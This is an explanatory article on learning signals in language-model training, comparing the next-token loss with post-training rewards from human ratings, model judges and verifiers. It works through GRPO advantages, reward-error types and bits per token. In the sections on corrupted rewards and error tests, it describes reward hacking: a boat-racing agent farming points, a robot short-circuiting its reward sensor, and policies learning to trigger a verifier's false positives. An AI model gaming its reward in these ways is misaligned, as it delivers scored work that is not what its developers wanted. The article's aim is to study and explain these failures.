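# Why reward signals in post-training are noisier than the next-token loss

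## How pretraining and post-training give a model its learning signal

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it in two phases. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training covers all later training and turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

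Fang and Sankararaman, in *A hitchhiker's guide into LLM post-training*, illustrate the difference between pretrained and post-trained models with the prompt "What is the capital city of U.S", which has no question mark. A model that has only been pretrained first adds the question mark, because one usually follows such a sentence, and then continues the text. A post-trained model replies "Washington, D.C."

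The model also learns from different kinds of information in the two phases. In pretraining, the text comes from a real document, so at every position the training program can compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works from scores, has no original document to supply those tokens, so the model writes a whole answer and a grader gives it a single number.

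### The next-token loss

Pretraining minimises the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text. For a text of T tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

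Suppose a web page continues the prompt with "? Washington, D.C.", treated here as the three tokens "?", "Washington" and ", D.C." If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the token losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The overall loss is their average, 0.77. Most of it comes from "Washington". If the model had given that token a probability of 0.5, the overall loss would have been 0.54.

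The lookup also provides a correction for every token in the vocabulary. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is the probability the model gave the token, minus 1 if the token actually came next. At the second position, the slope is −0.75 for "Washington" and +0.1 for a rival that had a probability of 0.1. Training moves against the slope, so it pushes "Washington" up and pushes each rival down in proportion to its probability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so each position in a text yields more than 100,000 separate corrections.

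None of this requires anyone to judge whether the text is good. If the next words on the page had been "New York", the loss would have pushed the model towards them just as precisely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Their human evaluators preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had only been pretrained.

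### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but changes the text. The developer collects good answers and trains the model to predict them token by token. According to PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), an explainer for engineers, the only important difference from pretraining is that the prompt stays in the input but is left out of the loss. The model therefore learns to produce the answer but not the question. In the example above, if the question mark is part of the prompt, only "Washington" and ", D.C." count, and the loss is 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning also uses much less text, at most a few billion tokens compared with trillions in pretraining.

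Much of post-training uses no reward. This part has targets as exact as those of pretraining, but the loss on them may not measure how highly people rate the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and a supervised dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The next-token loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because further training improved people's ratings of the answers.

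Judgments of quality can also enter at this stage, before any reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, as PyTorch describes it, the model generates around ten answers to a prompt, a ranking system selects the best, and the model trains on that answer with the ordinary next-token loss. If the ranking system selects a worse answer by mistake, the model trains on it in the same way.

Some developers skip imitation and go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on training models to reason, describes a version called R1-Zero that was trained this way. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the reasoning the model developed.

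### Reinforcement learning from scores

Imitation needs someone to supply the answer. Reinforcement learning needs only someone, or something, able to grade one. The field has its own words for the parts. The language model in training is the policy, seen as a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A complete answer sampled from it is a rollout, and the number the rollout earns is its reward. The loop runs as follows:

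1. The training program draws a prompt from a collection.
2. The policy writes several rollouts for that prompt. It samples each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. A grader gives each rollout a reward.
4. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which states how much better the rollout did than some baseline.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of rollouts with a negative advantage become less so. The next round starts from the changed policy.

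The baseline in step 4 is there because a raw reward means little alone. A score of 1 is no news if every answer to that prompt would have earned 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt, together with the rollout's own. If μ is that average and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage of rollout i, which earned the reward r_i, is:

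$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A grader scores four rollouts for the capital-city prompt, giving 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else. If one rollout is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| New York City | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Philadelphia was the capital until 1800. | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
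| The U.S. has fifty states. | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The second reply is false, while the third and fourth are true but irrelevant. All three get the same score, so the policy can't learn from it which fault to correct. The score also doesn't distinguish between tokens within a rollout. *PaperGym* (2026) points out that GRPO's single score treats all tokens uniformly, so the word "capital" in the Philadelphia reply gets the same downward push as the rest of the sentence.

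*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the convention for the standard deviation. The table divides the sum of the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. A training course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, follows the sample convention. For eight answers, four of them right, it reports a standard deviation of 0.53 instead of 0.50. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

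Real runs use larger groups and far longer answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each step of the R1-Zero run sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout. Each step therefore produced 512 rewards for up to 16.8 million tokens, whereas pretraining on the same amount of text would provide a target at every token.

Most such runs add a KL penalty, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the grader is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.

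Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reinforcement learning loop. It trains the model with a classification loss on recorded pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning is not always the last stage of post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model generated its own rollouts, and the specialists supplied a full set of probabilities for every token. This gave the final model a signal much closer to the detailed one used in pretraining, although errors in the reward scores could still reach it through what the specialists had learned.

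### What stands in for helpful, harmless and correct

The loop accepts any number as a reward. Ideally, that number would be the intended reward, the score the designer would give with perfect judgment, but nobody can write a formula for it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that helps users solve their tasks, does not mislead them and causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and no program can determine those properties directly from a string of tokens. Developers therefore use three kinds of substitute.

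The oldest source of reward in this setting is human comparison, which gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a network that outputs one score for an answer, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model links the difference in scores to the probability of a preference. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the contractors' rankings affected the policy only through the reward model's predictions. Lambert (2025) calls such a reward "at best a proxy objective" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning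 from Human Feedback*.

A judge is a language model that grades answers. It may follow a general instruction or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge assesses each criterion and the program combines the results into one number. If a rubric for the capital-city prompt asked for the right city, a direct reply and no more than one sentence, the Philadelphia answer might pass one of the three criteria and score 0.33, where the simple grader gave 0. Judges have been replacing older reward models in at least some large projects. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself acted as the judge, guided by rubrics, and was trained to judge well. As a result, the company needed only a small, varied set of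 human labels.

Ordinary code can grade answers to some tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer passes a check and zero if it fails. In mathematics, the function compares the final answer with a key, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque.

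In practice, developers combine the three. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The 66,000 comparisons used to train its helpfulness model came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The helpfulness model therefore learned DeepSeek-V3's preferences, and the policy learned from that model's scores.

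Many practitioners conclude that the reward is a noisier signal than the next-token loss, and that the quality of the feedback therefore determines how good the model can become. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, attributes part of the difficulty of preference training to its proxy rewards and "noisier data". PyTorch goes further, arguing that the accuracy of whatever supplies the reward limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that with a poor judge the model will "learn noise". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues nearly the opposite, that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. These two sources may be describing different kinds of error, since a grader that makes random mistakes and one that always favours long answers are both inaccurate, but only the second gives the policy a consistent bias to learn.

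## Four things that are called noise

People use the word "noise" for both random mistakes and consistent biases in grading. They also use it for a training run whose updates jump about although every score is correct, and for a score that faithfully measures the wrong thing. These are four different problems:

- Sampling variance comes from the luck of which rollouts the policy writes. Suppose the policy gets the capital-city prompt right a quarter of the time, and a perfect grader scores four rollouts. In 32% of such groups all four get the same score and the update is zero. The other groups contain one, two or three correct replies, and each mix gives a different update.
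- Random error is a mistake that strikes answers of equal quality equally often, whatever else is in them. A grader whose finger slips on one reply in ten makes errors of this kind.
- Systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer, such as its length.
- A wrongly specified goal gives scores that follow the instructions perfectly when the instructions ask for the wrong thing. If the rule is to accept any reply containing "Washington", then "George Washington was the first president" earns full marks, and the grader has made no mistake.

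*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic errors in a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an answer passes. Earlier experiments mostly imitated a faulty verifier by flipping rewards at random, but real verifiers tend to err in patterns.

### Where each one sits in the reward

For a prompt x and an answer y, the observed reward r is the intended reward r* plus a systematic error b and a random error ε:

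$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Sampling variance comes from y, which the policy draws at random, rather than from a separate term. It therefore remains even when b and ε are both zero.

The wrongly specified goal sits inside b. Let s(x,y) be the score that a perfect reading of the instructions would give. The systematic error then has two parts:

$$b(x,y) = \underbrace{s(x,y) - r^*(x,y)}_{\text{wrong goal}} + \underbrace{m(x,y)}_{\text{wrong measurement}}$$

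For the George Washington reply, s is 1, r* is 0 and m is 0, so the whole error comes from the rule. The policy gets only the total, so it would learn the same thing if the rule were sound and the grader had misapplied it. The difference matters to anyone repairing the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a better judge corrects wrong verdicts but leaves a badly written rubric unchanged.

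The division also depends on what the designer intends, which Gupta and Joshi say "is already a choice". For example, a mathematics solution may contain two mistakes that cancel, so that the final number is right. A reward of 1 is correct if the designer wants right answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

Random error needs some care when the reward is pass or fail, because its average is not zero. A grader can only mark a wrong answer up and a right answer down. If it accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, Gupta and Joshi give the average observed reward as:

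$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2), right answers average a reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference between these averages, 0.7, is called Youden's J, and it would be 1 for a perfect verifier. As long as J is positive, the average update is still in the right direction, but weaker. At zero the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

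Random error also adds to the spread of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the variance of a noisy reward combines uncertainty from the policy's sampling with uncertainty from the grader. For the policy that is right a quarter of the time, a perfect grader gives a reward variance of 0.188. The faulty grader above gives 0.199, of which 0.108 comes from its errors. Because the total barely changes, a developer who looks only at the spread of rewards in a training log would probably not notice that more than half of it is now error.

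### Corrupted rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers studied the term b before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) describes an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward. A corruption function maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. The two may agree in most states.

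Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. They also imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. The game counted the boat's points correctly, but points were the wrong goal, whereas the robot's sensor is broken. They treat both as reward corruption because the observed reward is high while the true reward is low. They consider this harder to deal with than ordinary noise, which most reinforcement learning methods allow for, because a corrupted reward may be wrong even on average.

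They also prove that scores alone cannot reveal the corruption. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the change, so the agent observes the same scores in both. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. A policy that earns a high true reward in one world earns a low one in the other, so no policy can do well in both. If every kind of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

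Developers are better off than the robot because they know something about how their grader fails and can check some answers by other means. Everitt and colleagues likewise get positive results by assuming that some states are safe from corruption, or by giving the agent richer data than its own rewards.

### Two tests

One way to tell these kinds of error apart is by whether they average out over more samples, meaning either more rollouts or more gradings of the same rollout. More rollouts reduce both sampling variance and the scatter from random error. Regrading doesn't reduce sampling variance, but it reveals when a grader gives the same rollout different scores.

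Averaging over more rollouts does not remove a systematic error in the reward if the error changes with the policy's behaviour. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that weights each rollout's update by its reward. Averaging reduces the variance of the update but leaves the bias. A bonus of 0.1 on every answer does not bias the update, because the policy cannot earn more of it by changing its behaviour.

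The other test is whether the policy can learn to cause the error. Egashira and colleagues note that under random error, the false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training. Under systematic error, the rates can change because the policy may learn to trigger some mistakes and avoid others. A developer can check for such changes by measuring the rates again on fresh rollouts. In one run by Egashira and colleagues, with a verifier that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps.

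An error can be repeatable without being exploitable. If an answer key has a wrong entry, the checker returns the same wrong verdict every time it runs, so regrading doesn't help. But the policy can't exploit the mistake unless it can work out what the wrong entry is. Gupta and Joshi classify such cases separately, as systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit, and find that they behave much like random noise.

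An error that depends on the answer may also be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an answer will generally not become more probable if its mistaken reward is still below the policy's initial average. For example, if the average is 0.5 and a worthless answer earns 0.3 instead of 0, training still makes that answer less probable. The exception is when the grader marks an excellent answer below the average, because training then makes a good answer less probable.

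### Five hard cases

| Case | Does it average out over repeated grading? | Can the policy learn to cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tired annotator | Mostly | Only if tiredness affects some answers more than others |
| Annotators who like long answers | No | Yes |
| A test suite missing one edge case | No | Only if the gap makes some answers easier to get through |
| A judge that gives two different grades | Yes, towards the judge's own average | Not if the grades scatter evenly |
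| Two users who want different things | No | It can learn to please the larger group |

Annotator fatigue may cause systematic errors as well as random ones. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and they include lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. They add that fatigue causes more errors when tasks are long or complex. If tired annotators skim the ends of long answers, mistakes there go unpenalized, and the policy could learn this pattern. A second annotator at the end of the same shift would probably miss the same mistakes.

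If annotators prefer long answers, collecting more labels from them only gives a more precise estimate of that preference. A different pool of annotators might help. But the preference may not be an error, because the people the model is for may also prefer long answers.

Suppose a test suite for a function that averages a list of numbers never tries an empty list. An otherwise correct program that crashes on empty lists passes every time. The suite measures the goal badly if the task description said that empty lists must work, but if nobody thought to mention them, the goal itself was incomplete. In both cases, programs that handle empty lists and programs that crash on them score 1, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards either kind. A suite that a program could pass by printing memorised outputs would be more dangerous, because the policy could earn a reward it would otherwise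 miss.

Averaging several grades from the same judge removes the random scatter but leaves any consistent error. Some consistent errors can be made random first. If a judge tends to favour whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order makes that bias help either answer at random, so averaging removes it. DeepSeek did both when it judged each pair four times in random order. Scatter can still matter if vague answers get more variable grades than clear ones, because rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, and a more variable grade is more likely to be very high by chance.

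The two users differ from the other cases because neither has made a mistake. One wants a two-line reply and the other wants the full explanation. The average of their ratings describes neither of them, and more ratings would only show how many people prefer each kind of reply. Kraus and Kroll argue that such disagreement is signal, and that how to treat it depends on the task. If two people disagree about how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, their labels contain information about them. A single score per answer can't record that information, so the designer has to decide whose wishes count, which is part of specifying the goal.

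Agreement among coders doesn't prove that a measure is good either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, that wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television so that its coders would agree. The coders agreed, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The study had little random error, but few viewers would have accepted its measure of violence.

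### The next-token loss on the same list

Pretraining has sampling variance too. Each batch is a small sample of the corpus, and even a perfect model cannot predict text with certainty. Suppose that in some context "coffee" comes next 60% of the time and "tea" 40%, and the model gives exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is 0.67 and cannot fall any further. Even so, the slope for the "coffee" score is −0.4 whenever "coffee" appears and +0.6 whenever "tea" does, and these slopes cancel only over many examples. Both words are valid targets, because the objective is to match how often people write each one.

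Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the part of the loss that no model can remove the irreducible loss. It estimates the entropy of the data, meaning its built-in unpredictability. The rest, the reducible loss, estimates the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula of this type to the final losses of more than 400 models:

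$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated E at 1.82. They later learned that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which helped explain why its values fit the data less well than theirs. Both versions of the formula imply that roughly nine tenths of the loss is irreducible for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

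That share is much less certain than the two fits suggest. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) added one exponent to the formula and predicted the losses of larger runs more accurately. The estimated floor fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on the paper's own set of runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on another. The paper doesn't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off. Fits can also differ widely when the formula is kept fixed. For four published sets of runs, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one, but their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

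*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) provides better evidence that the unpredictability comes from the text. It compares three kinds of transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on the same collection of stories. For all three, uncertainty about the next token fell at the same characteristic rate as the context grew longer.

Errors in the corpus count as a wrongly specified goal rather than noise in the loss. If a web page calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the loss still correctly measures how well the model predicts the page. The loss is wrong only if the developer wanted true statements. The model also can't make such errors more common, because the text is fixed before training starts.

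The next-token loss has no counterpart to a grader's error, because once the text is given, the loss is calculated directly from the model's probabilities. The training loss is also an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text, as long as the model does not see the same text twice. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this when they used the smoothed training loss in place of a test loss.

The next-token loss is an exact measure of prediction, but it is a worse measure than a reward of what developers want from an assistant. This is why people preferred the small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. InstructGPT's reward came from a model of contractors' opinions that was sometimes wrong, but those opinions were much closer to what the developers wanted than next-token prediction was.

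### Two readings of "noisier"

The claim that rewards are noisier than the next-token loss can mean that they produce updates that vary more from batch to batch. To test this, a researcher would freeze a model, compute updates from many independent batches with each signal, and compare how widely the updates spread relative to their average. The result may depend on whether the batches are matched by tokens, examples or compute, so the researcher has to state which. Better grading would remove only part of the variability, because sampling variance remains even when every score is right.

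The claim can also mean that rewards measure their own target less exactly than the next-token loss measures its target. A researcher could check this by grading a sample of rollouts with both the training grader and the most careful grading available, then comparing the scores. The check needs repeating during training because the policy changes what it writes. The fair target is the score the instructions call for, s in the equation above. Using the intended reward instead would count a wrongly specified goal as an error in rewards but not in the next-token loss. The next-token loss has no error by this measure, so the open question is how large the error is for each kind of reward.

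Errors in the reward and variance in the update can occur separately. An arithmetic problem with a correct key and a reliable checker gives almost exact rewards, but the update still depends on which rollouts happened to be sampled. A reward model that always gives the same answer the same score can produce a very steady update if the batch is large enough, even when that update favors answers the reward model scores too highly.

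## Why one score per answer gives a variable signal

Even with a perfect grader, the update varies with the rollouts sampled from the policy. The amount of variation depends largely on the policy's success rate.

### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. For a prompt x, that average is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

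$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The training program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. It can't compute the sum directly, because there are far too many possible answers. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself writes:

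$$\nabla J = \sum_y r\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

To estimate the policy gradient, the program samples some rollouts, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, and averages the results.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward, or the advantage computed from it, multiplies the gradient of every token. If a 5,000-token solution fails because of one slip, the update lowers the probability of all 5,000 tokens, including the correct work before the slip. Correct steps also appear in solutions that succeed, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel over many rollouts, but not in a small batch.

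The next-token gradient is the gradient of the log-probability of the token that came next, computed without a reward or sampling from the policy. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is also a special case of the policy gradient, in which the answer is one token long and the reward is 1/p for the right token, where p is the model's probability for that token, and 0 for any other.

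In the capital-city example, "Washington" had a probability of 0.25, so its reward would be 4. If the program had to find the word by sampling, it would get no update three times out of four and an update four times too large the other time. For a token with a probability of 0.001, it would get no update 999 times out of 1,000 and an update 1,000 times too large the other time. Pretraining avoids this variance because the program looks up the right token and calculates the average update exactly.

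Ordinary rewards also lack the factor of 1/p. If "Washington" earned a reward of 1, the average push on its raw score would be p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p under the next-token loss. At p = 0.25, these are about 0.19 and 0.75. At p = 0.001, they are about 0.001 and 0.999. So when success is rare, the policy gradient is small on average as well as variable.

### Baselines and larger groups

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout being scored. On average, the subtracted term is the baseline times the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1.

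A baseline can still reduce the variance. Treat the capital-city reply as a single choice that the policy gets right a quarter of the time. Without a baseline, sampling the right reply raises its raw score by 0.75, and sampling a wrong one changes nothing. With a baseline of 0.25, sampling the right reply raises its raw score by 0.56, and sampling a wrong one raises the right reply's score by 0.06, because making the wrong reply less probable makes the right one more probable. The average increase is 0.19 with or without the baseline, but the baseline cuts the variance from 0.105 to 0.047. At a pass rate of 90%, however, using the average reward as the baseline increases the variance in this example, because each rare failure then causes a large update.

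Some algorithms use the average reward of the other rollouts in the group as the baseline, which keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO includes the rollout's own reward in the average. This multiplies every difference between a reward and the baseline by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, and doesn't change the direction of the average update. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update more, because it gives extra weight to groups in which successes or failures are rare.

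Sampling more rollouts reduces the variance without adding bias, but it takes a lot of compute. The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many rollouts.

### How often a group teaches anything

Under GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, a group teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. If the policy passes with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G rollouts is:

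$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At a pass rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers produces an update. That group usually has a single success, with an advantage of 2.65, while each failure has an advantage of −0.38. A hard prompt therefore usually contributes nothing and occasionally produces a large update based on one answer. At a pass rate of 99%, the figures are the same with the signs reversed, because the rare answer is a failure.

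Very hard prompts are common in real training sets. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a collection of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and gave two models 50 attempts at each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%. The models may still be able to solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 50 attempts about 60% of the time.

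They also derived a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, meaning the squared length of the average update divided by its variance. For N rollouts, at least three, and a pass rate below 1/4 or above 3/4:

$$\text{SNR} < 4N\,p(1-p)$$

With 24 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is below 0.95. Under the standard assumptions Zhang, Arora and colleagues use, a single update on that prompt is guaranteed to improve the average reward only if the ratio is above 1. More rollouts raise the limit, but the computing required rises just as fast. On the project's web page, they conclude that when success is rare, the useful signal per unit of computing is at best proportional to the pass rate.

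Their remedy is a program that first samples four to eight rollouts for a prompt and drops the prompt if they all pass or all fail. It then samples the rest, up to 24, for the prompts that remain. Training reached its target accuracies 3.3 times faster on average, with a range of 1.1 to 6.1 times. Since September 2025 the preprint has carried a warning that an issue under investigation may change the results. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the general point by proving that the expected improvement has a lower bound that depends on the variance of success, which is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. Its filtering method improved results by up to 12% in less than half the training steps of standard GRPO.

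Apart from sampling noise, the expected gradient can itself be very small. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, however poor those rewards are. Even infinitely many rollouts would not help, because the average itself is tiny. A reward model can also cause this by giving good and bad answers nearly the same score. The next-token loss avoids the problem because its gradient need not vanish while the model is still far from the target.

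Razin and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, older models. In three of seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread. The models often continued the prompt as if it were a document instead of doing the task, so nearly all their answers were equally bad. A short round of supervised fine-tuning solved the problem, while raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. This helps explain why developers usually train models to imitate good answers before training them on scores.

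### Counting the bits

Information theory gives another way to compare the two signals. A bit is the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, then revealing that answer provides −log₂ p bits. If the model makes a guess and learns only whether it was right, the outcome provides on average at most the binary entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

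| Chance of being right | Bits from the revealed answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the revealed answer provides almost 900 times as much information as the verdict does on average. The two provide equal amounts at 50%. Above that, the verdict provides more, because an occasional failure is more surprising than seeing the expected answer again.

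The table covers a single guess. In practice, a document provides the correct answer at every token, whereas a rollout may run to thousands of tokens before it is scored. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course, while a pass-or-fail reward on a reasoning chain of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. When an AI agent generates a million tokens for a task, the figure is below one millionth of a bit per token.

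Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the limit for pretraining is generous. The formula fitted to Chinchilla implies that nine tenths of the loss is irreducible. If so, only about 0.3 of those 3 bits can help a model predict new text, which is still 3,000 times the figure for the 10,000-token chain.

Pretraining also gets noisier as it goes on, because text is partly unpredictable. Early in training, the model can learn something from most tokens. Later, it has learned most of the regularities, and the corrections for words it could not have predicted, such as "tea" instead of "coffee", can outweigh those from the few tokens it can still learn from. This may be one reason developers increase the batch size during pretraining. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks, by contrast, has its noisiest updates at the start, when successes are rare.

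*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more precise bit count. A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of the rollout's log-probability by the rollout's advantage. The policy alone determines that gradient, so only the advantage can carry information about what the grader rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, the update contains at most log₂ B bits about the reward, regardless of model size or rollout length.

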